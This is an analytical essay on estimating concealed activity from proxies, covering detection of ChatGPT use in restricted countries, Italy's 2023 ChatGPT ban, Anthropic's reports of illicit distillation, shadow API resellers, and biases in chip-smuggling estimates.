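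Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, used a classifier to test whether OpenAI's restrictions kept scientists in countries such as China, Russia and Iran from using ChatGPT. They collected about 234,000 preprints (papers shared online before peer review) posted to the biomedical servers bioRxiv and medRxiv between March 2019 and March 2024, and a random sample of about 106,000 from arXiv, which mainly covers computer science, physics and mathematics.

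The classifier was trained on abstracts written before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and on versions of them polished by ChatGPT, so the origin of each was known. Each polished version was made with one of six prompts, such as a request to make the abstract clearer or more concise. The originals comprised 5,000 abstracts from the biomedical servers and 20,000 from arXiv, where the vocabulary was harder for the classifier to learn. The classifier averages the probabilities from four standard text-classification methods and flags an abstract if the average is above 50%.

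Bao and colleagues then tested the detector on abstracts that were not in its training data. They also ran it on preprints from before ChatGPT's release, almost none of which it should have flagged.

| | bioRxiv and medRxiv | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in tests | 96.3% | 92.8% |
| False positives in tests | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Flagged before ChatGPT, countries with access | 2.01% | 4.45% |
| Flagged before ChatGPT, countries without access | 2.35% | 2.77% |

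A further test used 70 published papers whose authors had declared that AI helped with the writing. The classifier detected almost 99% of them, while the commercial detectors GPTZero and ZeroGPT detected 24% and 20%. This test is valuable because the authors used AI in their own way, without the six prompts. But authors who declare AI use may be those who relied on it most, so the classifier could do worse on papers that AI had edited only lightly.

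#### The size of the gap

By August 2023, the classifier was flagging about 12.6% of preprints overall, with 22.3% for China and 11.1% for countries with legal access. These shares seem to be uncorrected for classifier errors, because the series is above zero even before ChatGPT existed. Correcting with the error rates from the tests lowers the overall share to 10 or 11%. Using each group's own false-positive rate instead gives about 21 to 22% for China and 8 to 10% for countries with access, depending on which servers' rates one applies, so the gap widens slightly.

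According to the paper's abstract, use was "7.7% higher" in restricted countries. This is a difference in percentage points, because it comes from regressions that predict an outcome of 0 or 1 for each preprint. A relative difference of 7.7% would mean about 12% in restricted countries against 11% elsewhere. In the main regressions, the gap is 7.9 points on the biomedical servers and 2.2 points on arXiv. Both gaps are smaller than the 11-point gap between China and the countries with access in August 2023, partly because the regressions compare preprints in similar fields and average over 16 months, including the first weeks, when there was hardly any gap.

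Those first weeks should have been the cleanest test, because ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot until Google announced a rival on 6 February 2023, so nearly all model-assisted text must have come from it. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference between restricted and unrestricted countries in this period in their main regressions. But when they classified arXiv papers by the country of the first or last author alone, use was significantly lower in restricted countries, by 2.5 to 2.9 points.

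The classifier's errors explain much of the restrictions' apparent early effect. Even before ChatGPT existed, the share of arXiv preprints it flagged was 1.7 percentage points lower for countries without access. On the biomedical servers, the regression's starting level for countries with access was 2.6%, barely above the 2% that the classifier had flagged by mistake. Few scientists could have written and posted a paper with ChatGPT's help within ten weeks of its release, so there was almost no use to compare.

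The later gap is too large for false positives to explain, though different writing habits could account for part of it. A scientist who writes in a second language may let ChatGPT rewrite the whole abstract, while a native speaker may accept only a few changes, which the classifier misses. The tests found no significantly higher error rates for countries without access, but every abstract in those tests came from the same six prompts. If 22% of abstracts in both groups had been assisted, the classifier would have had to catch 93% of the assisted Chinese abstracts and only 43% of those from countries with access to produce the August figures. A difference in detection that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could have widened the gap.

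#### What the restrictions prevented

Restrictions may have reduced use even though it was higher in restricted countries. Without them, Chinese use might have been 30%. Bao and colleagues tried to address this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, assuming that scientists there have a similar need for help with their English. Use was again 2.2 points higher in the restricted countries over the full period. That makes a large effect of the restrictions less likely, but demand for ChatGPT could still differ between China and South Korea, for example, for reasons unrelated to English.

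The result is also mostly about China, which accounts for over 80% of the preprints from countries without access. It concerns scientists, who may be more determined than other people to get help with English. Preprints that the classifier flagged got slightly more views and downloads, but not more citations.

The classifier estimates a share of abstracts, which doesn't measure the number of users or requests. Someone can use ChatGPT every day to write code without leaving a trace in an abstract, and polishing an abstract can take a single request. Surveys count more kinds of use and give higher figures. Bao and colleagues cite one in which 31% of postdoctoral researchers said they used language models and another in which 76% of academics used some form of generative AI. Estimating the number of barred scientists who use ChatGPT would require knowing how many users there are for each one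 who polishes an abstract, and assuming that this ratio is the same in Shanghai as in Seoul.

### Why the same test would fail today

Repeating the study on preprints from 2026 would not measure the same thing, because a high flagged share in Chinese abstracts could now come entirely from permitted models. In early 2023, a Chinese scientist had almost no legal alternative to ChatGPT. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in March of that year, but only people with an invitation code could use it until the end of August. Strong Chinese models, including those of DeepSeek and Moonshot, are now legal and easy to get.

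It is hard to tell from a text which model wrote it. A classifier trained to detect one version of ChatGPT may also flag text from any model with a similar style. Chinese models may share parts of that style, because developers often train new models on the answers of older ones. If a Chinese company trained its model on ChatGPT's answers, a scientist in Beijing could legally use that model to produce an abstract that looks like ChatGPT's work. A classifier trained to tell current models apart would help, but it would have to work on abstracts that people wrote and a model only edited, which contain much less of the model's wording than text it wrote from scratch.

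Even in the original study, the evidence that the model was ChatGPT is weaker for China than elsewhere. Bao and colleagues note that ChatGPT accounted for about 90% of Google searches for major language models from June 2023 to June 2024. But Google is blocked in mainland China, so its search figures are weak evidence of which models people there preferred. The limited release of Ernie Bot is better evidence, but only for the months before September 2023, and the study runs to March 2024.

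The correction for false positives also gets harder to apply as time passes. Bao and colleagues could measure the false-positive rate on abstracts from before November 2022, when almost nobody had a model to help them. No later collection of abstracts comes with the same guarantee. If scientists' own vocabulary has changed since then, the old rate is wrong, and nobody can easily measure the new one. (The next section deals with how telltale words became rarer once they were famous.)

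The method can still measure the total use of language models in scientific writing, in China or anywhere else. To separate barred from permitted use, a researcher needs a moment when access changed but little else did.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On Friday 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT on privacy grounds. The ban took effect the next day and lasted until 28 April. Unlike scientists in China, Italians had been using ChatGPT legally for four months before they lost access, while people in neighbouring countries kept it.

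Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for signs that Italians had got around their country's ban on ChatGPT. They tracked daily Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and daily user numbers for Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. They used data from other EU countries to estimate what each series would have looked like without the ban, and attributed the difference to the ban.

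On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the ban, VPN searches were 52.2 points higher than the estimate of what they would have been without it. The increase averaged 20.6 points over the working week, so Monday accounts for about half of the week's extra searches. Google publishes searches as an index in which the busiest day in the chosen period scores 100, so a rise of 52.2 is about half the distance from zero to that peak. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe the points as percentage points of the share of searches, which can't be literally true because over half of Italy's Google searches would then have been about VPNs.

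The Tor figures are harder to interpret than the VPN searches and are weaker evidence. The number of people connecting through bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the network, was 9 to 10% higher over the week, while the number using ordinary entry points hardly changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that Italians chose bridges because they are harder for firewalls to identify. But traffic reaches a website from the point where it leaves Tor, whichever way it entered, so bridges gave no particular advantage in reaching ChatGPT. The increase may come from people whose own networks blocked Tor, or it may be chance, since the result is only moderately significant (p = 0.039) and was one of two they tested.

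#### What a search series counts

Search data are very good for dating a change. The jump in Italy came on the first working day of the ban, and no other EU country had a similar jump, so the ban is by far the most likely cause. The index can also show that a term's share of all searches was twice as high on one day as on another.

The number of VPN searches cannot show how many people used ChatGPT despite the ban. Some people search five times before they find what they want, while others already have a VPN and never search. Some searchers had read about the ban and were merely curious, and others wanted a VPN for something else. Kreitmeir and Raschky caution that searches may show only what people say they want, not what they do, so they also looked at Tor.

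Searches are also a flow, while the number of people with access is a stock, so searches can fall while use holds steady. Suppose 100,000 Italians each searched twice on the Monday, installed a VPN and never searched again. The series would show 200,000 extra searches on Monday and none by Friday, although all 100,000 still had access. The Italian series fell over the three days after the Monday, and the search data alone are not enough to tell whether use held steady or people gave up.

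The series has no anchor. A survey of Italian users in April 2023 could have provided one, as could a VPN company's count of new customers who then opened ChatGPT. Even with an anchor, the Italian figures would not apply to China, because many Chinese internet users had VPNs to reach other blocked sites long before ChatGPT existed and did not need to search for one when OpenAI left China off its list.

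#### Developers' output as a second trace

If a tool makes people more productive, their output should fall when it is banned and recover when they get around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky applied this idea to the public activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days of Italy's ban, Italian programmers with an organisational affiliation were about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software. The difference then disappeared, which Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute to programmers finding ways around the ban.

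The 50% drop is based on small numbers. On an average day, 2.4% of these programmers made a release. The sample contained about 960 affiliated Italians, so about a dozen fewer people made a release on each of the two days. The ban had no significant effect on the other measures of their output, or on any measure for programmers without an affiliation. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Code* that Kreitmeir and Raschky, in a later paper (2024), compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output.

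Bonabi and colleagues studied the same ban by following 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months. They found that Italian programmers' productivity, measured by new projects, code contributions and requests to merge code, fell by 6.4% during the four weeks without ChatGPT, and that the number of programming languages they took up fell by 8.4%.

When users get around a ban, its measured effect is smaller. If a fraction c of the users who relied on ChatGPT kept using it, the measured fall is (1 − c) times the fall that a fully effective ban would have caused. If half of them kept using it, a measured fall of 6.4% would correspond to 12.8% under a fully effective ban. Bonabi and colleagues tested for VPN use and switching to other models, and report that neither is likely to have changed their results materially.

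An estimator could solve the formula for c using the measured fall, but only by knowing the full effect of losing ChatGPT on the same programmers, which no study of the ban could observe. The two studies also suggest different values of c. If all Italian programmers had regained access to ChatGPT within two days, as the first explanation of the recovery implies, Bonabi and colleagues should have found little effect over four weeks. If hardly any had, the VPN searches must have come mainly from other people or not led to ChatGPT use. Some programmers may well have returned to ChatGPT within days while many others waited for the ban to end.

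### What a provider's logs show

A provider can count the requests its models receive, but its logs list barred users under other identities. Anthropic has nevertheless published figures for one kind of barred use, which it calls illicit distillation. Distillation means training a less capable model on the answers of a stronger one, and developers routinely do it with their own models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, a February 2026 post, Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Babu reports for Reuters, in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*, that the three companies did not immediately respond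 to requests for comment.

In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter that Reuters saw. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) puts the alleged activity at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By that time Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to that accusation.

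#### How Anthropic identifies a user

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. MiniMax's traffic fitted its published product plans, and nearly half of it moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

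These different kinds of evidence would be hard to explain if the accounts had belonged to unrelated customers, but they are better for identifying who was behind a campaign than for measuring its exact size. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers buy access from resellers, one of which was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Counting every exchange on such an account would attribute other people's requests to the developer, while counting only requests that look like distillation would miss the developer's ordinary use. Anthropic also misses any account it has not recognised. The published totals could therefore be too high or too low.

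Anthropic also has a stake in these figures. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports export controls on chips, which it said in its February post are more necessary because of distillation. These interests are no reason to think the figures are false, and only Anthropic could have counted the exchanges. But the only public evidence for each total is Anthropic's own statement, which outsiders can't check.

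In September it became harder to decide who counts as a user. Internazionale reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and used the answers as training data. Someone who typed a question into Moonshot's Kimi chatbot may therefore have got an answer from Claude without knowing it. The user in Anthropic's log is a false account run by a barred company, but the person who asked the question could be anywhere and had not tried to use Claude. Such exchanges should be included in an estimate of barred companies' use, but not in an estimate of how many people set out to use a barred model.

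#### Three totals that do not make a series

If the three figures formed a single series, they would show a more than ninefold increase in seven months, from 16 million in February to 28.8 million in June and 151 million in September.

| Disclosure | Accused | Period of the traffic | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Not stated | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
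| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500, at the peak |

The February figure of sixteen million exchanges has no time period, so it can't be turned into a rate. It also covers different companies from the other two figures. Nearly four fifths of it comes from MiniMax, and if Anthropic had not found that campaign, the total would have been about 3.6 million. A series made of such totals mostly reflects which large campaigns Anthropic happened to discover, and it also rises when Anthropic looks harder.

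The June and September figures both concern Alibaba, and their periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June. If the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter were evenly spread over time, about 23 million fell in the overlap. The September total may include these. Alibaba's total from 22 April to the end of July would be about 157 million exchanges if it does, or about 180 million if the two disclosures describe separate campaigns.

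Daily averages don't show whether Alibaba's use grew over the summer. The June figure is equivalent to 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days, and the September figure to 1.6 million a day over 92 days. Alibaba's use may have more than doubled, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to the same campaign after June and revised its count for May upwards. Only recounting the earlier weeks with the September methods would show which explanation is right.

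The numbers of accounts are even less comparable, since they fall from 25,000 to 3,500 while the exchanges multiply. In the passage CyberScoop quotes, the September report links the 3,500 accounts to the peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account. The June figures give only 26 per account per day if every account was active for the whole period, but Anthropic says that a new account replaces each one it bans. If the average June account lasted three days, fewer than 1,700 were active at a time, and each sent almost 400 exchanges a day. The 25,000 would then be a running total and the 3,500 a count at one moment.

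CyberScoop counts seven Chinese developers in the September report's section on distillation, compared with three in February. That count has the same weakness, because some of the seven may have been using Claude long before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic says it chose the report's cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how common barred use is. They also leave out people in China who use Claude through borrowed accounts and don't train models.

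### Resellers and the model behind the name

Resellers also leave traces. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a model. A shadow API is an unofficial service that resells access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without disclosing how it gets that access. Its sales can include countries where the official provider does not offer the models.

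Researchers who use shadow APIs sometimes reveal this in their published code, which contains the web address that their software contacts. Zhang and colleagues examined 2,113 papers with public code from two leading AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 that used a language model through an API, and 21 of those (23%) used at least one shadow API. They then searched for the same addresses elsewhere and found 17 services and 187 papers, mostly by authors at institutions in places with restricted access, such as China.

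Unlike the word "delve" in an abstract, an address in published code identifies the route to the model. The 23% is a share of only 92 papers, so its 90% interval is roughly 16 to 30%. The 187 papers are all those that the search found, and no share can be calculated from them. Some researchers in permitted countries choose resellers for their lower prices, so the 23% is not a rate of barred use. It also excludes anyone who removed the address before publishing the code or who reached an official API through a false account.

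Published code also shows which model the researchers requested, but the service may have supplied a different one. Zhang and colleagues tested three of the reseller services in depth. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through each of the three. They also sent specially designed questions to 24 endpoints (each one model at one service) and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (46%) failed this fingerprint test, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's.

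A failed test does not prove fraud, because fingerprinting gives probabilities and an unreliable service can also produce odd answers. Zhang and colleagues describe the evidence as consistent with a substituted model only where the answers match a specific other model. They also warn against applying the results to the other 14 services. A service that passed the test one week could also switch models the next.

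The 46% also includes DeepSeek's models, which nobody in China needs a reseller to reach, so it doesn't measure barred use alone. The 24 endpoints appear to be eight models at each of the three services, and two of the eight are DeepSeek's, which leaves 18 endpoints for OpenAI's and Google's models. Between 5 and 11 of those 18 failed, or 28 to 61%, depending on how many of the eleven failures were DeepSeek endpoints. The share of requests that went to the wrong model could be outside even that range, since one popular endpoint may handle more traffic than all the others together.

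When resellers substitute another model for a barred one, the barred model answers fewer requests than users make for it. Suppose barred users send 100 requests for Claude through resellers, who pass on 60 and answer the rest with a cheaper model, and Anthropic recognises half of those it receives. In a survey, the users would report 100 uses of Claude, while Anthropic would report 30. Both would accurately report what they observed, but Claude would have answered 60 requests from barred users.

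## How concealment biases the estimates

If barred users send 60 requests to Claude through resellers and Anthropic recognises 30 of them, half of the activity appears in its figures. The visible share, v, is the fraction of an activity that still appears in a given proxy, so here v is 0.5. If the resellers hide their customers better and Anthropic recognises only 15 of the 60 requests, its count halves although use hasn't changed.

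With the visible share included, the model becomes:

x = k·v·y + z

Suppose the conversion ratio k is constant and the baseline z is constant and close to zero. Comparing two dates then gives:

x₂ / x₁ = (y₂ / y₁) · (v₂ / v₁)

For small changes, growth in the proxy is roughly growth in the activity plus growth in the visible share. If the activity grows by 10% while the visible share shrinks by 6%, this approximation gives 4% growth in the proxy, and the exact figure is 3.4%.

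Large changes in an activity and in its visible share can cancel out in the proxy. Suppose an activity doubles from 100 to 200 while its visible share, v, falls from 50% to 25%. With k equal to 1, the proxy is 50 on both dates. An estimator with a reliable count from the first date would multiply the proxy by two and report 100 both times, which is half the true figure on the second date. An anchor like this count fixes the product of k and v only for the date of the observation, and it goes out of date as people learn to hide the activity.

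### Two proxies can agree and both be wrong

An estimator might hope to catch this error by adding a second proxy. With both baselines subtracted, the two records are x₁ = k₁·v₁·y and x₂ = k₂·v₂·y, where the subscripts now refer to proxies instead of dates. Dividing one by the other gives:

x₁ / x₂ = (k₁·v₁) / (k₂·v₂)

The activity y cancels out, so if both conversion ratios are known, the comparison gives only the ratio of the two visible shares. Multiplying y by any number c and dividing both visible shares by c would leave the records unchanged, as long as neither share went above 100%. More proxies don't help, because each one adds an equation and a new unknown visible share.

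| | Activity | Visible to proxy A | Visible to proxy B | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 50% | 20% | 50 | 20 |
| Second year | 200 | 25% | 10% | 50 | 20 |

A new law can give everyone in a trade a reason to hide from both customs officers and reporters, so the share of activity visible to each can halve at the same time. This would be an odd coincidence if the two shares were unrelated. Both proxies in this example are flat, and their agreement would make most people more confident that nothing had changed, even though activity could have doubled while both visible shares halved.

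Disagreement between proxies is more informative than agreement, because if one doubles and the other stays flat, at least one visible share, conversion ratio or baseline must have changed. Extra proxies can also raise the minimum estimate, since the activity can't be smaller than the largest amount any single proxy shows.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with unreported disease. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, modelled recorded tuberculosis cases in Brazil as the product of true incidence and the reporting rate. They point out that a given count fits high incidence with poor reporting as well as it fits low incidence with good reporting. To choose between them, a researcher needs either complete counts from some places or outside information about the average reporting rate. Stoner and colleagues had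 no complete local counts, so they used World Health Organization estimates, based on separate studies, that Brazil detected 91% of cases in 2012 and 84% in 2013. If true incidence had stayed the same, that drop in detection would have lowered the recorded total by about 8%.

### Observations that separate activity from visibility

Some traces are outside the control of the people who leave them. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used one such trace, satellite data on air pollution, to study American air-quality monitors that operate only one day in six, on a known schedule. The satellites observe the same areas every day, and their data showed significantly worse air when the monitors were off, so the monitors alone would have made the air look cleaner than it was. Zou attributes the difference to polluters cutting emissions on monitored days.

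The nearest equivalents for computing power are electricity use and cooling. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. But these traces don't distinguish smuggled chips from legal ones, so they are better for checking a country's total compute than the smuggled part.

Auditing a random sample of chips, for example by tracing the serial numbers of smuggled ones, measures the visible share directly. Repeating the audit shows how the share changes. If the proxy had recorded 50 of 100 sampled chips in one year and 25 of 100 in the next, the visible share would have fallen by about 25 percentage points, with a 90% interval of roughly 14 to 36. That would be enough to reject the flat series in the table. The sample must be random because chips uncovered by investigations are easier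 to find than the rest and would make the visible share look too high.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists inspections among the ways to find undeclared AI clusters. Surprise inspections work because nobody has time to prepare. An inspection gives the true figure for one site, which is enough to recalibrate a proxy there. A national estimate would require inspectors to choose sites at random, including unsuspected ones.

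#### An accidental audit

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. The collapse worked much like a surprise audit, because new auditors, regulators, investors and reporters began looking closely at the firm's former clients. This kind of estimate requires hidden activity to become more visible while its amount stays the same. That condition held because the frauds already existed, so the companies could not respond to the scrutiny by committing fewer of them.

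The scrutiny uncovered three times as much fraud at Andersen's former clients as at other companies, according to University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. If fraud was equally common in both groups, the normal detection rate is a third of the rate under scrutiny. Scrutiny can't detect more than 100% of fraud, so the normal rate is at most one third.

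Epoch AI used a 33% detection rate for corporate fraud as a guide to chip smuggling, and that figure appears to come from this study. If so, it is an upper limit, and the true rate for fraud could be well below it. The chip trade has had no comparable event, such as a large server distributor going bankrupt and its administrators opening all of its sales records.

### Bounds from a minimum visible share

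Without an audit, an estimator may still be able to argue that the visible share is at least some minimum, m. Since it can't be more than 100%, the activity must lie between two limits:

(x − z) / k ≤ y ≤ (x − z) / (k·m)

If the proxy is 50, k is 1, there is no baseline and at least 20% of the activity is visible, the activity is between 50 and 250. If the proxy is the same at two dates and only this minimum share is known for each, the activity could have changed by anything from a fivefold fall to a fivefold rise.

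Further information narrows the range. If an anchor puts the activity at 100 on the first date, the visible share on that date was 50%. If concealment has not decreased since, the visible share is now between 20% and 50%, and the activity is between 100 and 250, so it has not fallen and has grown by at most a factor of 2.5. This range includes the true value of 200, even though the proxy has not changed.

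The upper limit is only as reliable as the minimum, m, used to calculate it. Lowering m from 20% to 10% raises the upper limit from 250 to 500 but leaves the lower limit unchanged. An estimator who cannot defend any minimum can give only the lower limit.

The same approach works for matched lists of cases. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, replace the assumption that two lists are independent with a range for how strongly they depend on each other. They measure dependence by an odds ratio, which is 1 for independent lists and higher if being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other. Take again the 20 schemes on the prosecutors' list and the 15 on the journalists' list, with six on both. Fourteen schemes are then known only to prosecutors and nine only to journalists, and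 the expected number on neither list is:

missing schemes = odds ratio × (14 × 9) / 6 = 21 × odds ratio

If the lists are independent, the total is 50, as before. If the odds ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 4, the total is between 50 and 113, before allowing for chance. With no limit on the odds ratio, the total has no upper limit. Adding lists may not solve this, since *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that no total can be identified from lists that are "irreparably dependent".

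A total that is hard to hide can also give an upper limit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in their production figures can be traced to an owning company. They expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million can be traced too, which would leave about a million chips as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster. This method avoids guessing a visible share for hidden sites, but it assumes that the known owners still have their chips. The 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites had a known buyer, so a tally of buyers could count them as traced.

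### Which way each proxy errs

Concealment doesn't push every proxy down. An estimator who treats the visible share as constant will make different errors with different kinds of record.

| Proxy | What changes it besides the activity | Likely error in estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of open activity, such as dealers' advertisements or chips named on customs forms | It falls as people hide more. | Too low |
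| Seizures, prosecutions and banned accounts | It rises as officials or providers look harder. | Too high while their effort grows |
| Searches for circumvention tools | It rises when people first need to hide, then falls once they have what they need. | Too high at first, possibly too low later |
| Residuals, such as chips with no known owner | It rises when lawful owners disclose less. | Too high |
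| Electricity use and cooling equipment | It changes little if people hide only who owns the chips or where they came from. | Small |

Some proxies rise with concealment itself, as VPN searches in Italy did in April 2023. Even if the same number of people used ChatGPT before and after Italy's ban on it, the ban gave them a new reason to search for a way to appear to be abroad.

Two proxies with errors in opposite directions can be more useful together than two with errors in the same direction. Suppose dealers' advertisements grow by 10% and prosecutions by 60%. If dealers have become more secretive and prosecutors more active, smuggling has probably grown by between 10% and 60%. But it could have grown by more than 60% if smugglers have also become much better at avoiding prosecution.

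#### Correcting seizures for effort

*Dissecting the Illegal Ivory Trade* (Underwood, Burn and Milliken, 2013) analysed more than 11,000 ivory seizure records from 1996 to 2011. A shipment enters the database only if officials seize it and somebody reports the seizure, so the share of shipments recorded is the seizure rate multiplied by the reporting rate. Both rates vary between countries and over time.

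Underwood and colleagues modeled each country's seizure and reporting rates using variables such as the rule of law and a score for how diligently the country reports to the convention on wildlife trade. Data collection effort had the greatest effect. Cameroon had reported far fewer small seizures of raw ivory than the United States, but both rates were also much lower there. After correction for these rates, Cameroon had an estimated number of transactions similar to that of the United States from 1996 to 1998 and higher in later years.

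The corrected series shows that the illegal trade roughly tripled between 1998 and 2011. It can't be converted into tonnes of ivory, because nobody observed the overall seizure rate and the model estimates only relative differences. The trend could also be wrong if enforcement changed worldwide in a way the chosen variables miss. Two of the four variables in the final model came from the seizure database, so they are not fully independent checks.

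Chip seizures in Malaysia need a similar correction. In June 2025, the trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Permits became mandatory the following month. Customs officers had much less reason to stop such servers before then, so the two seizures in 2026 are weak evidence that smuggling through the country had grown. An estimator would need to know how many shipments officers inspected in each period. If they inspected ten times as many in 2026, smuggling could have fallen even if seizures rose fivefold.

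### New controls change two things at once

Analysts often compare a proxy before and after a new rule, as researchers did with the Italian ban. The rule is likely to change both the activity and how visible it is, so the comparison measures the two changes combined.

Epoch AI says that the American controls of October 2023 and April 2025 increased the incentive to smuggle. The controls also gave sellers more to hide and reporters more reason to investigate. Sales of the H20 chip had been legal and appeared in Nvidia's accounts, but from April 2025 it was an offence to export the chip without a licence. The *Financial Times* investigated sales in the months that followed, but no newspaper had measured sales in the previous three months in the same way.

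If press reports of smuggling double after a rule, smuggling may have doubled while the visible share stayed the same. It may also have quadrupled while the visible share halved, or stayed level while reporters uncovered twice as much of it. The date of the rule doesn't show which of these happened. Stoner and colleagues found a general version of this problem in simulations. The researcher had to decide in advance whether a variable affected the true number of cases or the reporting of them, because the model alone could not distinguish the two.

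Timing sometimes helps distinguish concealment from a real fall in supply. Dealers can take down advertisements in a day, while a new supply route may take months to organise. An immediate fall in advertisements followed by a slow rise in prices would suggest that dealers hid first and supply tightened later. Combining both changes into one annual figure hides the order in which they happened.

Arrests have similarly mixed effects. Epoch AI suggests that the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow of chips. If fewer cases emerge in 2027, the remaining smugglers may have stopped, or they may have learned from the indictments what investigators look for.

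### Activity that moves to another channel

In March 2025, four employees of a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives holding 4.8 petabytes of training data, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. The company had rented 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre to train a model, which the engineers planned to take back to China.

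The company had access to about 2,400 chips, at the usual eight per server, without importing any. These chips would not have appeared in court cases, dealer counts or customs records, and an estimate of smuggling should leave them out. But using a smuggling estimate to track how much advanced compute Chinese companies have introduces an error. If companies rent chips they would otherwise have smuggled, the estimate falls while their access to compute stays the same.

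The Chinese company also changed its place of registration. It had first signed the rental contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, but when Singapore tightened its checks, the data centre asked it to register in Malaysia instead. A series counting Chinese-owned customers registered in Singapore would have fallen, and one for Malaysia would have risen, even though the company was renting from the same data centre.

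Seer and Tseng argue in *Courting the "compute neutrals"* that controls based on where chips are shipped will leak unless they also cover where chips are used. Estimates based on shipments also miss where chips are used. Adding up all the channels fixes this only if the estimator corrects each channel for the share of it that is visible.

Suppose Chinese companies use a million H100e, half smuggled and half rented. If 40% of the smuggled compute and 20% of the rented compute is visible, the visible total is 300,000 H100e. If 200,000 H100e then shifts from smuggled to rented, the visible total falls to 260,000. An estimator who still applied the old average visible share of 30% would report a 13% fall in total compute, although the total had not changed.

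This shift could now reverse, because the American rule of November 2026 makes such rentals harder. Some customers may turn to smuggled chips, and others to Chinese-made chips or smaller foreign data centres. Smuggling cases could therefore rise in 2027 even if total compute falls.

### Publishing a proxy changes behaviour

In March and April 2024, researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the 1.3 million abstracts posted to arXiv from 2018 to 2024. They found that "delve", "intricate" and other listed words began to appear less often in April 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which attracts less suspicion, continued to become more common.

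Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were still using language models but had begun to avoid the famous words. Other researchers had suggested that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, caused the decline in those words, but Geng and Trotta argue that the decline came too early for that. The timing is good evidence about the first few weeks of the decline, but much weaker evidence about 2025 and 2026, when authors had many newer models to choose from.

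*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers at a leading conference on human–computer interaction, found that "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Over the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. The study suggests that newer models stopped producing some of the words earlier models favored, because writers who were avoiding such words would have dropped all of them. That argument is weak, since writers can avoid only the words they have heard about.

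Tests on the models themselves are more persuasive. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that a 2026 model used the newer telltale words at least as often as real abstracts from that year, but used the fading ones far less often. The study also notes that it chose the fading words because they were unusually frequent in 2024, so some decline was likely by chance alone. Authors probably caused the first drop, and newer models probably caused much of the later one.

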